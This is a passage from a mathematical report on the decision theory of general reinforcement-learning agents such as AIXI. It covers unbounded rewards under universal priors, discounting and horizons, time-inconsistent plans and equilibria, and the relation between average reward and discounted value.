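
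### Unbounded rewards under a universal prior

Bounding the rewards in each environment separately does not guarantee that values are finite for AIXI, because its mixture contains infinitely many environments. Leike proves that a policy's value in a mixture is the average of its values in the individual environments, weighted by how credible each one is given the history so far. This average can be infinite even if each value is finite.

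Let environment n pay 2^n at the first step and nothing afterwards, whatever the agent does. Its program consists of a fixed part and the number n. Writing n in binary with every digit doubled, followed by an end marker, takes about 2·log₂(n) bits. The prior weight of environment n is therefore at least a constant times 1/n². Apart from that constant, these environments contribute at least

Σ 2^n/n² = 2 + 1 + 8/9 + 1 + 32/25 + 16/9 + …

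The terms shrink until n = 3 and then grow. The first ten add up to about 31, the twentieth alone is about 2,621, and the sum is infinite. Discounting does not help, because every payment comes at the first step. A single reward bound for all environments makes the sum finite, because the prior weights add up to at most 1.

Smaller prior weights would not solve the problem. If environment n had weight 1/4^n, the sum would be finite, but environments that pay 8^n would make it infinite again. The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved a general theorem of this kind. In his model the environment is a function that gives a percept for every sequence of actions, and a utility function assigns a real number to every infinite sequence of percepts. He makes two assumptions about the agent's prior:

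- Every computable environment has positive probability.
- A program can calculate, from the description of any such environment, a positive lower bound on its probability.

He also assumes that utility is "computably unbounded from above". This means that a program can compute, for some finite sequences of percepts, a lower bound on the utility of every continuation, and these bounds can be arbitrarily large. Nonnegative rewards without an upper bound satisfy this assumption because the total is at least the sum of the rewards already received. He proves that the expected utility of every policy is then either undefined or +∞. If utility is computably unbounded in both directions, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

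The proof uses a function B(j), the largest number that any of the first j programs outputs before halting. Like the "busy beaver" numbers, B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each j, de Blanc constructs an environment that repeats all the percepts seen so far and runs the program that outputs B(j). The environment then searches for a sequence of percepts with a certified utility of at least B(j) and delivers it whatever the agent does. The assumption on the prior implies that, for some computable function f, the jth environment has probability at least 1/f(j). B(j) exceeds f(j) for infinitely many j, so infinitely many environments each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility.

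AIXI's prior satisfies the assumption because a constant times 1/i² is a computable lower bound on the weight of the i-th program. De Blanc's environments always return a percept, while some of AIXI's may stop, but both classes contain the environments that cause the divergence. An earlier version, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007), shows that when an agent chooses a single input to an unknown function, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

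Learning does not remove the difficulty, because the environments in the proof agree with everything the agent has observed. An unfinished note, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, illustrates this with a program that contains all the agent's past observations and then simulates a huge number of long, happy lives. Storing the observations multiplies the prior weight by a constant. Specifying a number m takes about log₂(m) more bits, and the number of lives can grow far faster with m than the weight shrinks. The note's weight of about 1/m is slightly too large, because such weights would sum to infinity, but a weight of 1/m² leads to the same conclusion.

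The note lists a "leverage penalty" as a possible reply but does not develop it. The general idea is to reduce the probability of a hypothesis in proportion to how much is at stake in it. Such a prior can avoid de Blanc's theorem by violating his assumption about lower bounds. Calculating the penalty may require running the environment's program until the size of its reward is known, and there is no way to tell in advance whether that will ever happen. Another drawback is that the agent's beliefs then depend on its goals, so two agents with the same evidence but different utility functions would disagree about which world they are in.

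De Blanc suggests a smaller class of environments, a utility function that depends on more than percepts, an uncomputable one, or a bounded one, which he considers perhaps the simplest. His example of an uncomputable utility is the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence, which is unbounded but, he writes, has a finite expectation under any policy. This holds for computable policies under the prior he uses as an illustration, which gives the i-th program a weight proportional to 1/2^i, but it fails for AIXI's prior. For each k, there are 2^k environments that output one number from 2^k to 2^(k+1) − 1 and then only blanks. Each has a weight of at least a constant times 1/(2^k·k²), and more than half of the numbers have complexity at least k − 1. Together these environments contribute at least a constant times 1/k to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite, because the sum of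 1/k over all k is infinite.

Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition rules out unbounded utility when the sets of actions and percepts are finite. The uniform bound from the previous section gives a length n such that any two continuations of the same length-n history have utilities within 1 of each other. Only finitely many histories have length n, so utility is bounded above and below.

### Puzzles about infinite decisions

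Leike also defends the reward bound by noting that unbounded rewards lead to pathological problems in which optimal actions are hard to define. He cites *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004), a philosophy paper about agents who make infinitely many choices that each seem favourable but end up with a loss.

One of its puzzles concerns a coin tossed until it lands tails. Bet 1 pays $3 if the first toss is tails and loses $1 if the coin never lands tails, which has probability 0. Bet 2 loses $4 if the first tails comes on toss 1 and pays $9 if it comes on toss 2. Bet 3 loses $10 if the first tails comes on toss 2 and pays $21 if it comes on toss 3, and the list continues in the same way. Bet 1 has an expected value of $1.50, and every later bet n has an expected value of 1/2^n dollars, so the first n bets together have an expected value of 2 −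 1/2^n dollars. But anyone who takes all the bets loses exactly $1, because the win on one bet is always a dollar less than the loss on the next.

This is the same discontinuity as in the waiting environment. The expected loss and the expected win on bet n both approach $3 as n grows, so the difference between them shrinks to zero but the late bets never become negligible.

In another puzzle, a lottery ticket A is worth some power of 2 in dollars, with an infinite expected value. Ticket B is worth twice as much as A with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7, except that B is worth $2 if A is worth $1. Whatever A is worth, B's expected value is at least 1/7 higher. The probabilities are symmetric, so whatever B is worth, A's expected value is also at least 1/7 higher. An owner who pays a cent for each exchange can trade A for B and then B for A, and ends up with the original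 ticket and two cents less.

Arntzenius and colleagues call a ban on unbounded utilities and infinite choices a "craven line of retreat" rather than concluding that utility should be bounded. They describe a person, Methuselah, whose preferences seem coherent but require unbounded utility. For any probability p above 0, some number of extra years of life is large enough that he prefers a chance p of getting them to a guaranteed dollar. If his utility had an upper limit, a small enough p would make the chance worth less than the dollar, however many years it offered.

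Their solution is to evaluate complete patterns of choices instead of single ones, and they accept that there may be no best pattern. If a person could choose any finite lifespan and utility grew with its length towards a limit, picking a very large number would still be useful advice, since it would bring utility close to the limit. If utility grew in proportion to the lifespan, they argue, one could only rank the options. In this report's terms, near-optimal choices exist only in the bounded case. Leike's restriction is compatible with their defence of unbounded utility, because Leike wants a setting in which optimal policies exist, while they ask which preferences a rational person may have.

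Bounding utility does not remove all of these puzzles. In "Satan's Apple", Eve may take any of infinitely many pieces of an apple, but God expels her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Suppose piece t is worth 1/2^t and expulsion costs 2, so her utility always lies between −2 and 1. Taking the first n pieces gives 1 − 1/2^n, and taking all of them gives −1. If she decides one piece at a time, taking the next piece always looks better than leaving it, whatever she does later, so she takes them all. Similarly, in the waiting environment, an agent that always chooses the action with the higher optimal value waits forever and receives nothing. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls this pattern "discontinuity at infinity", in which a sequence of ever better choices converges to a choice whose utility is much lower than the limit of their utilities.

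Arntzenius and colleagues argue that Eve would do well if she could commit herself at the start to taking, say, the first million pieces. If she cannot, and her present choice does not influence later ones, they hold that she is rational and merely unlucky to lack this ability. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) rejects the principle behind this defence, that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot commit themselves. The problem does not arise when rewards are bounded and have summable weights. Eve's penalty depends on whether she takes infinitely many pieces, which no finite part of the history determines, so no discounted sum of bounded rewards can represent it.

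## Fixed lifetimes, moving horizons and plans that change

Bounded rewards and summable weights guarantee an optimal policy, but someone still has to choose the weights. People often call this choosing a horizon, a word with three meanings.

- With a fixed lifetime m, every reward up to step m counts equally and later rewards count for nothing. For m = 100, the agent has 100 rewards ahead of it at step 1 and 11 at step 90.
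- With a moving horizon, the agent counts the next H rewards at every step, so the end point moves forward as the agent ages.
- The effective horizon is a property of a discount function, not a cut-off, so rewards beyond it still count a little.

In the waiting environment, an agent with weights of 0.9^t stops at step 3, while an agent with a moving horizon of 44 steps never stops, even though the first agent's effective horizon is also 44 steps.

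### Fixed lifetimes

A fixed lifetime of m steps always has an optimal policy. The existence theorem covers this case because the weights add up to m, but there is also a simpler proof. Policies can differ in only finitely many ways through step m, so at least one has the highest value. We can find an optimal policy by working backwards. For each possible history before step m, we choose the action with the highest expected reward. We then do the same for step m − 1, including the reward expected from the choice at step m, and continue back to step 1.

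For AIXI, this guarantee can be empty, because *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that for every fixed lifetime m there is a universal mixture under which all policies are optimal. The proof builds this mixture, for two actions 0 and 1, from a universal computer whose programs all start with m extra bits. The computer uses these bits to decide which of the agent's first m actions to flip before it runs the rest of the program. Every pattern of flips gets the same weight, so the mixture's predictions for the first m steps don't depend on what the agent does. The construction is unnatural, since the shortest program is longer than m bits, and it fails if the lifetime increases while the computer stays the same.

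A more general problem is that the lifetime m may be unknown in advance. Following the limit of the optimal policies as m grows does not always solve this. In the undiscounted waiting environment, stopping at step t gives a single reward of t/(t+1). The optimal agent with lifetime m waits until step m and receives m/(m+1), which is 0.99 for m = 99. As m grows, these policies converge to never stopping, which earns 0.

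In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in AIXI. Under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy", he describes an agent that can take s² days of holiday after s consecutive days of work, and gets a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and nothing for work. An agent with a lifetime of 110 days does best to work for 10 days and then take 100 off. With 10,100 days, it works for 100 and takes 10,000 off. As the lifetime grows, the holiday starts later, and in the limit the agent works forever and gets no reward. The example goes back to *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, an early paper on AIXI.

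This failure is more serious than the one in the waiting environment, where the total reward at stake is below 1 and becomes negligible when averaged over a long life. Here the optimal average reward approaches 1 per day as the lifetime grows, but the limit policy gets 0. Some policies do well over an unlimited life. Alternating two days of work with four of holiday gives an average of 2/3, and following work periods of 1, 2, 3, … days with holidays of 1, 4, 9, … days gives an average that approaches 1.

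Hutter considers several alternatives to the arbitrary number m. Geometric weights replace it with another arbitrary time scale, 1/(1−γ). Weights such as 1/t² avoid a fixed scale, because the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. He finds this appealing, since people of age k rarely plan more than about k years ahead, but he is uncomfortable with limiting foresight from the start. He prefers the weight 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number t. Its effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. These weights are not computable, so Leike's assumption of a computable discount function excludes them.

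*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* raises another objection to very long horizons. The proof that AIXI's predictions become accurate applies only when the history is much longer than the horizon, which is never true of an infinite horizon. Hutter is unsure whether any large, simple choice, such as 2^(2^16) steps, would work or whether the horizon will be a central problem for planning. *From AGI to ASI*, from 2026, still lists a specified horizon or discount among AIXI's core assumptions.

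### When plans stay the same

With a moving horizon, the weight of a given reward depends on when the agent evaluates it, so a moving horizon is not a discount function in the sense used so far. With H = 2, for example, the reward at step 3 has weight 0 at step 1 and weight 1 at step 2. Lattimore and Hutter describe such agents with a discount matrix, which has a separate list of weights for each age of the agent. Its entry d(k, t) is the weight that the agent at step k gives to the reward at step t, for t ≥ k.

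A discount matrix is time consistent if, in every environment, the weights of all ages agree on which policies are optimal from then on. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds exactly when each later list of weights is a rescaling of the first:

d(k, t) = α_k · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k, with α_k > 0

Multiplying all weights by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the policies, because it multiplies every policy's value by that number. For the converse, suppose the agent can have either a reward r₁ at step t₁ or a reward r₂ at step t₂, with the rewards chosen so that it is indifferent at age 1. If the matrix is consistent, the agent must also be indifferent at age k, so the weights on t₁ and t₂ have the same ratio at both ages. This is true for every pair of steps, so the weights at age k are a rescaling of those at age 1.

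With a moving horizon of H = 2, the ratio between the weights of two steps can change, and the agent's plan can change with it. For example, an agent can choose between a reward of 1/2 at step 2 and a reward of 1 at step 3. At step 1 it plans to take the earlier reward, because step 3 has no weight. At step 2 both steps have weight 1, so it takes the later reward.

The table compares the weights on steps 2, 3 and 4 at ages 1 and 2.

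| Discount | Weights at age 1 | Weights at age 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, (1/2)^delay | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 1, 1/2, 1/4 | always 2 |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 | 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 | always 1 |
| Fixed lifetime, m = 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | always 1 |
| Moving horizon, H = 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | changes |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + delay) | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 2, 3/2, 4/3 |

Any single list of weights that the agent keeps for life is therefore consistent. This includes 1/(t(t+1)), so an agent can become more far-sighted with age without changing its plans. Lattimore and Hutter give a practical reason to want this. An agent with geometric weights that repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payout rates may settle permanently on the worse machine, because the benefits of further testing come too far in the future.

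Geometric discounting is special among weights that depend only on the delay. Let d(k, t) = w(t − k). For k = 2, the theorem requires w(t − 2) = α · w(t − 1) for every t from 2 onward, so each extra step of delay divides the weight by the same number α. Then

w(n) = w(0) · γ^n, with γ = 1/α

and the weights are summable only if γ < 1. The economist Robert Strotz proved the corresponding result for continuous time in 1955.

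Hyperbolic discounting, w(n) = 1/(1 + κn), also depends only on the delay but is not geometric, so it is inconsistent. Economists use it to model the common human tendency to prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 today to $110 tomorrow. With κ = 0.2 per day, the distant payments are worth 100/7 = 14.3 and 110/7.2 = 15.3, and the near ones 100 and 110/1.2 = 91.7. The preference reverses when the smaller payment is five days away. With a constant daily factor γ, the larger payment is better at any distance if γ is above 10/11.

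Hyperbolic weights are also not summable, so an optimal plan may not exist even at a single age. Raising the denominator to a power slightly above 1 makes the weights summable but still not time-consistent.

### An agent that always stops tomorrow

In the waiting environment, an agent with a moving horizon of 2 compares stopping now with stopping at the next step. At step 1 the rewards are 1/2 and 2/3, at step 2 they are 2/3 and 3/4, and at step 3 they are 3/4 and 4/5. Stopping at the next step is always better, so the agent always waits and receives nothing.

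An optimal plan exists at every step, so the existence theorem still holds. But the agent carries out only the first action of each plan, and the resulting policy is not optimal for the weights the agent uses at any age. The best actions after different histories can be combined into one optimal policy only if the weights stay the same up to rescaling.

A longer horizon does not help. For any H of 2 or more, the agent plans to stop at the last step it counts, but that step moves later each time, so it never stops. An agent with H = 1 stops immediately and receives 1/2, so the agent with the shortest horizon does best in this environment. Lattimore and Hutter note that programs for games such as chess often search to a fixed depth and seldom have serious problems of this kind, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

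Inconsistency need not be disastrous in the waiting environment either. A hyperbolic agent always stops there by step 1/κ, because by then one step of delay lowers the discount weight by more than any later reward can make up for.

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues simulated agents that know their environment and plan by random search. One action gives a reward of 4 immediately. The other gives nothing until the agent has taken it six times in a row, and then gives 1,000. Over 200 steps, agents with geometric weights never changed their plans, and they collected a total reward of 33,000 if γ was at least 0.6 and 792 if it was at most 0.4. A hyperbolic agent with κ = 1.8 planned at every step to take the 4 now and start the sequence of six at the next step, so it never started and also collected 792.

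This last result does not follow from the reported settings. With κ = 1.8, starting at once is worth 1000/(1 + 9) = 100, and starting one step later is worth 4 + 1000/(1 + 10.8), or about 89, so an exact planner would start at once. Lamont and colleagues also report that agents with smaller κ were short-sighted and agents with larger κ far-sighted, although a larger κ gives less weight to delayed rewards. The simulation illustrates procrastination but does not show under which weights it occurs.

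### Weights that change only a little

Rounding errors make even geometric weights slightly inconsistent, so it matters whether small inconsistencies can cause large losses. Lattimore and Hutter measure the change between ages k and k + 1 by

D(k, k+1) = the sum of |d(k, i) − d(k+1, i)| over all steps i ≥ k + 1

The loss is the difference in value, judged by the weights of age 1, between the plan that is optimal at age 1 and what the agent actually does. Let t be a step after which no policy can expect more than ε under those weights. Then

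loss ≤ ε + D(1,2) + D(2,3) + … + D(t−1, t)

Each time the weights change, the agent may replace its plan with one that looks better under the new weights. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the sum limits the total loss from these replacements.

The preprint's bound has an unnecessary extra term, but it also uses a smaller t, which can make the bound false. It defines t as the step after which the *optimal* policy's expected reward is at most ε, although the agent may have left that policy by then. Suppose the agent can either collect a reward of 1 at step 2 and nothing afterwards, or enter a branch where it can start a stream of rewards between 0.99 and 1 per step. Each reward in the stream is slightly higher the later the agent starts it.

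- At age 1, step 2 has weight 1 and each of the next thousand steps has weight 0.001, so the plan is to collect the single reward.
- At age 2, the weight on step 2 falls to 0.98. The stream now looks better and the agent enters the branch.
- From age 3, the agent gives no weight to the present step and 0.001 to each of the thousand steps still to come. Starting the stream one step later therefore always looks slightly better.

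The agent collects almost nothing and loses nearly 1, but the preprint's formula gives t = 3 and bounds the loss at only about 0.022. The condition has to cover all policies, as it does in the preprint's existence theorem. That makes t later and raises the bound to about 1.02, which is consistent with the loss.

The bound shows when a moving horizon causes little loss. If an agent uses geometric weights but ignores everything more than H − 1 steps ahead, its weight lists for ages k and k + 1 differ only at step k + H, by γ^(k+H). These differences add up to at most a fraction γ^H of the total weight. For γ = 0.9 and H = 44, the loss is below 1% of the total weight. In the waiting environment, this agent stops at step 3 and receives 3/4. With equal weights over the next 44 steps, it would wait forever, and the bound would guarantee nothing because D(k, k+1) would be 1 at every step.

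### Playing against later selves

An agent that knows its weights will change can plan for the change. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a recovering alcoholic who pours the alcohol away in the morning because they know they will become short-sighted in the evening. They formalize this by treating the agent as a series of players, one for each step. Player k chooses only the action at step k and evaluates all rewards by the weights d(k, ·).

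For example, suppose player 1 weights the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2, and player 2 weights those at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. Player 1 can take a reward of 4, which it values at 8, and end the game. Or it can take a reward of 1 and let player 2 choose between a reward of 3 at step 2 and rewards of 1 and 3 at steps 2 and 3. Player 1 would prefer the sequence 1, 1, 3, which it values at 9. But player 2 values the immediate 3 at 9 and the other option at 6, so it will take the 3. That gives the sequence 1, 3, which player 1 values at only 5. An agent that ignores player 2's preferences continues and gets this value of 5, while one that works backwards from player 2's choice takes the reward of 4.

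The general solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy under which, after every history, no player can do better by changing only its own action. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one exists, for example when the weights at each age are summable. They cut the rewards off after step n, which makes the game finite, and solve it backwards from the end. The policies for n = 1, 2, 3, … have a convergent subsequence, by the same compactness argument as in the existence theorem. The limit of that subsequence is an equilibrium of the original game because value is continuous.

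The waiting environment with H = 2 has exactly two such equilibria. A player does better to wait if the next player will stop, and to stop if the next player will wait, since waiting would then earn nothing. So either the players at odd steps stop and the agent receives 1/2, or those at even steps stop and it receives 2/3. For general H, the same reasoning gives H equilibria, in each of which one player in every H stops. In the best of these for player 1, the agent stops at step H and receives H/(H+1), so for H = 44 the remedy raises the reward from 0 to 44/45.

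But this requires the players to coordinate on the same equilibrium, and the definition doesn't specify which one. Lattimore and Hutter consider this question surprisingly understudied and see it as another reason to use consistent weights. With consistent weights, every equilibrium is an optimal policy, so the difficulty disappears.

An equilibrium policy can also behave in a way that no fixed list of weights explains. If player 2's immediate option in the example pays 1 instead of 3, player 2 prefers 1 followed by 3, so player 1 continues instead of taking the 4. Player 1's choice between 4 and the sequence 1, 1, 3 has changed, although both options are the same as before. An agent that maximises value under one fixed list of weights would rank them the same way in both cases.

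The proof does not show how to compute an equilibrium. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies a special case in which the agent at step t discounts geometrically with a factor g(t) that changes with t. Suppose the agent can have a reward of 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At step 0, with a factor of 0.95, these are worth 85.7 and 89.6, so it plans to take the 110. If the factor falls to 0.75 at step 1, they are worth 56.3 and 46.4, so it switches to the 100.

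For Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, Gan and colleagues construct an equilibrium if the factors g(t) converge to a limit at which all optimal policies are equivalent. From some step onward, one fixed policy is optimal for every player, and working backwards from that step gives the earlier players' actions. They also prove that deciding whether some equilibrium starts with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. With a constant discount factor, an algorithm can find an optimal policy in polynomial time. Approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, exist under weaker conditions, and the paper gives an algorithm to compute them.

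## Average reward and values that do not exist

Discount weights, lifetimes and moving horizons all require a designer to decide how much later rewards count. The long-run average reward seems to avoid this decision, because it gives every reward the same weight. The average over the first m steps is

U_m = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m) / m

and the average reward is the limit of U_m as m grows, if that limit exists. If the policy or the environment is random, the usual definition takes the expected value of U_m before the limit.

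If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does U_m, but it may not converge. Suppose the rewards come in blocks of doubling length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. After 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 steps, the average is 1, 1/3, 5/7, 1/3, 21/31 and 1/3. It is exactly 1/3 at the end of every block of 0s and approaches 2/3 at the ends of the blocks of 1s. It keeps swinging because each block is longer than all earlier blocks together.

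Average reward can fail to exist even in an ordinary environment. If one button always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, an agent that switches between them in blocks that double in length has no long-run average reward.

### Lower and upper limits

The usual substitutes are the lower and upper limits of the average reward. The lower limit is the largest number L such that the averages eventually stay above any number smaller than L. The upper limit is the smallest number U such that the averages eventually stay below any number larger than U. For the doubling blocks, these limits are 1/3 and 2/3. If rewards are bounded, both limits always exist, and they are equal exactly when the average converges.

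The lower limit measures the agent's average reward at the worst possible late moments, and the upper limit measures it at the best. An agent choosing between the doubling blocks and a constant reward of 1/2 should take the constant reward under the lower limit and the blocks under the upper limit.

With random policies, it also matters whether one takes the limit or the expectation first. Suppose the agent's first action selects either the doubling blocks or their mirror image, in which the 1s and 0s are exchanged. Each sequence has a lower limit of 1/3. If the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin, its expected reward is 1/2 at every later step, so the lower limit of its expected average is 1/2. But in either sequence the actual average keeps returning to 1/3, so the expected lower limit is 1/3. Taking the expectation before the lower limit therefore lets an agent raise its value by tossing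 a coin, which is impossible with discounted value in a fixed environment. For the upper limit, taking the expectation first gives 1/2 and taking the limit first gives 2/3.

### Averages without a best policy

Even if every policy has an average reward, there may be no best policy. Suppose that at each step the agent can either wait, which gives a reward of 0, or leave. If it leaves at step t, it receives t/(t+1) at every later step, so its average reward is t/(t+1). If it never leaves, its average is 0. Choosing the leaving time at random gives a weighted mean of these values, which is still below 1. The supremum is 1, but no policy attains it.

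The reward has to continue forever. In the earlier waiting environment, stopping gives a reward only once, and a single reward adds at most 1/m to the average over m steps. Every policy there has a long-run average reward of 0, so every policy is optimal, including the one that waits forever.

Summable weights guarantee an optimal policy in the leaving environment too, but that policy's average reward can be well below the supremum. With weights 0.9^t, the best time to leave is step 3, as in the waiting environment, and leaving then gives an average reward of 3/4.

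Another problem is that a finite delay does not change the average. A billion rewards of 0 followed by 1 forever have the same average as 1 forever. Even infinitely many losses can leave the average unchanged. If the reward is 0 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on and 1 at all others, the average is still 1, because the fraction of rewards lost tends to 0 (only 20 of the first million are lost).

Suppose pressing a button once gives a reward of 1 at every later step. The best achievable average stays 1 no matter how long the agent waits before pressing. An agent that checks only whether its next action preserves the best achievable average can therefore wait forever and receive nothing, although an optimal policy exists. The existence proof showed that this cannot happen with bounded rewards and summable weights.

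### When average and discounted value agree

In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter takes an arbitrary fixed sequence of rewards between 0 and 1 and compares the average U_m of the first m rewards, as m grows, with the normalised discounted value V_k from step k onward, as k grows. He proves that the two limits are equal if both exist and the weights never increase. The equality can fail if the weights can increase. For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, weights that are zero at every odd step give a discounted value of 0 at all times, while the average tends to 1/2.

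Whether one limit guarantees the other depends on how fast the agent's horizon grows. Hutter measures the horizon at step k by Γ_k/γ_k, the total weight from step k onward divided by the weight of step k. This ratio stays at 10 for geometric weights with factor 0.9 and grows as k + 1 for weights 1/(t(t+1)).

- If Γ_k/γ_k grows at least in proportion to k, the existence of the average implies that the discounted value converges.
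- If it grows at most in proportion to k, convergence of the discounted value implies that the average exists.

These conditions cannot be weakened. For any nonincreasing weights that violate one of them, Hutter constructs a reward sequence for which the corresponding implication fails.

The proof of the first implication writes the discounted value as a combination of averages:

V_k = (1/Γ_k) · Σ_(j≥k) (γ_j − γ_(j+1)) · [ j·U_j − (k−1)·U_(k−1) ]

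The square bracket is the sum of the rewards from step k to step j, and the factors in front of it are never negative because the weights never increase. If all averages from step k − 1 onward are within ε of some number α, then V_k is within (1 + 2kγ_k/Γ_k)·ε of α. So if the averages converge to α and the ratio kγ_k/Γ_k stays bounded, V_k also converges to α. For geometric weights with factor 0.9, the ratio is k/10, which grows without limit, so the bound doesn't guarantee convergence.

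This failure occurs with the alternating rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. Their average is 1/2, but under geometric weights their discounted value oscillates forever, between about 0.526 and 0.474 when the factor is 0.9. With weights 1/(t(t+1)), the discounted value converges to 1/2, going from 0.693 at step 1 to 0.523 at step 11 and 0.502 at step 101.

The table compares three reward sequences made of alternating runs of 1s and 0s. A single number is a limit, and a range gives the lower and upper limits.

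| Measure | Steps from k that hold half the weight | Runs of length 1, 1, 1, … | Runs of length 1, 2, 3, … | Runs of length 1, 2, 4, … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | – | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| Geometric, factor 0.9 | 7 | 0.474 to 0.526 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | k | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| 1/(t·ln² t), from t = 2 | about k² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With geometric weights, the horizon eventually fits within a single run, so the value is close to 1 at the start of a long run of 1s and close to 0 at the start of a long run of 0s. With the weights in the last row, the horizon is so long that it always covers many runs, even when each run is twice as long as the one before. Weights such as 1/(t(t+1)) lie on the boundary between these cases, where the average reward has a limit exactly when the discounted value does.

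Hutter's theorems compare two ways of valuing the same rewards, but they do not establish whether a policy that maximises one measure also maximises the other. In the leaving environment, the policy that is optimal for the weights 0.9^t has an average value and a limiting discounted value that both equal 3/4, but other policies have averages arbitrarily close to 1.

### Regret and recovery from mistakes

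Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, give conditions under which a discounted optimal policy also does well on average. They measure performance by regret, which after m steps is the highest expected total reward any policy can achieve over those steps, minus the expected total of the policy in question. Regret is sublinear if its ratio to m goes to zero as m grows.

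The environment has to be recoverable. To test this, let the agent follow some policy up to step t, and compare the expected optimal value from there with the expected optimal value if the agent had acted optimally from the start. The environment is recoverable if the largest difference, over all policies, goes to zero as t grows. The discount function must also meet three conditions:

- Every weight is positive.
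- The weights never increase.
- The effective horizon grows more slowly than t, for every tolerance ε.

Under these conditions, the discounted optimal policy has sublinear regret. No policy can then improve on its lower or upper limit of expected average reward, so an average-optimal policy exists. The theorem also covers any policy whose expected shortfall from the optimal value goes to zero. One such policy is Thompson sampling, which draws an environment from the agent's current beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. For agents that are optimal for a mixture, such as AIXI, this shortfall does not in general go to zero.

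The leaving environment is not recoverable, because the agent can never undo its decision to leave. Over the first 10,000 steps, a policy that leaves at step 99 collects a total reward of about 9,802. The optimal policy for the weights 0.9^t leaves at step 3 and collects about 7,498, and in the long run its regret grows by about 1/4 per step.

Geometric weights satisfy all three conditions on the discount, but they make recoverability hard to satisfy. Suppose one room gives a reward of 1 per step, another gives none, and moving between them takes one step without reward. With discount factor 0.9, the optimal value is 1 in the good room and 0.9 in the bad room. A policy that stays in the bad room until step t has therefore lost 0.1 in value however large t is, so the environment is not recoverable. With weights e^(−√t)/√t, the effective horizon grows roughly like √t, so one step becomes an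 ever smaller part of the horizon and the loss shrinks to zero.

The geometric agent acts well here, since it moves to the good room immediately, but it does not in a longer environment. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a row of states with a small reward at one end and a large one at the other. Suppose the near end pays 0.01 per step, the far end pays 1 per step, and the walk between them takes 44 steps without reward. With discount factor 0.9, walking is worth 0.9^44 ≈ 0.0097 and staying is worth 0.01. The agent therefore stays forever and averages 0.01 per step instead of 1, although it could set out at any time. With discount weights e^(−√t)/√t, the optimal policy sets out at step 14.

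Leike and colleagues remark that if the effective horizon grows without limit, every process with finitely many states is recoverable as long as some policy leads from any state to any other in finite expected time. This holds even if the agent does not see the state. But the horizon must not grow too fast. Weights such as 1/t², whose horizon grows in proportion to t, violate the third condition. A learning agent with such a horizon might keep exploring for a constant fraction of it, and its regret could then grow linearly.

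An agent can have low regret without being nearly optimal at every late step. If it repeatedly chooses between a machine that always gives reward 1 and one that always gives reward 0, and picks the second only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, its regret grows logarithmically. But with geometric weights, its value at each of those steps is at least 1 − γ below the optimum.

### Finite Markov decision processes

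In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, there is always an average-optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. Some policies still have no average reward, as the two buttons show, but every stationary policy has one, because the share of time it spends in each state converges in every run.

In the row of states, walking to the far end is better than staying if γ^44 > 0.01, which holds for every discount factor γ between about 0.9006 and 1. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal from every state for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite process has a stationary deterministic policy of this kind.

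For a given starting state, the discounted value of a stationary policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies are either identical or equal at only finitely many values of γ. There are finitely many states and stationary deterministic policies, so above some threshold below 1, the ranking of these policies in each state no longer changes. For each γ, at least one of these policies is optimal from every state, so a policy that is optimal at one γ above the threshold is optimal at all larger ones.

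A Blackwell optimal policy also has the highest average reward. Its normalised discounted value converges to its average reward as γ approaches 1. For any other policy, the lower limit of the expected average reward is at most the lower limit of the normalised discounted value, which is at most the Blackwell optimal policy's average reward.

*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers all four ways of combining a lower or upper limit with an expectation, in either order. When the transition probabilities are fixed, all four have the same optimal value, which is the limit of the normalised discounted optimum. A single stationary deterministic policy attains this value from every state, even when policies can use the whole history. The coin toss between doubling blocks does not change the optimal value here, because a policy that produces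 such blocks is never better than the best stationary one.

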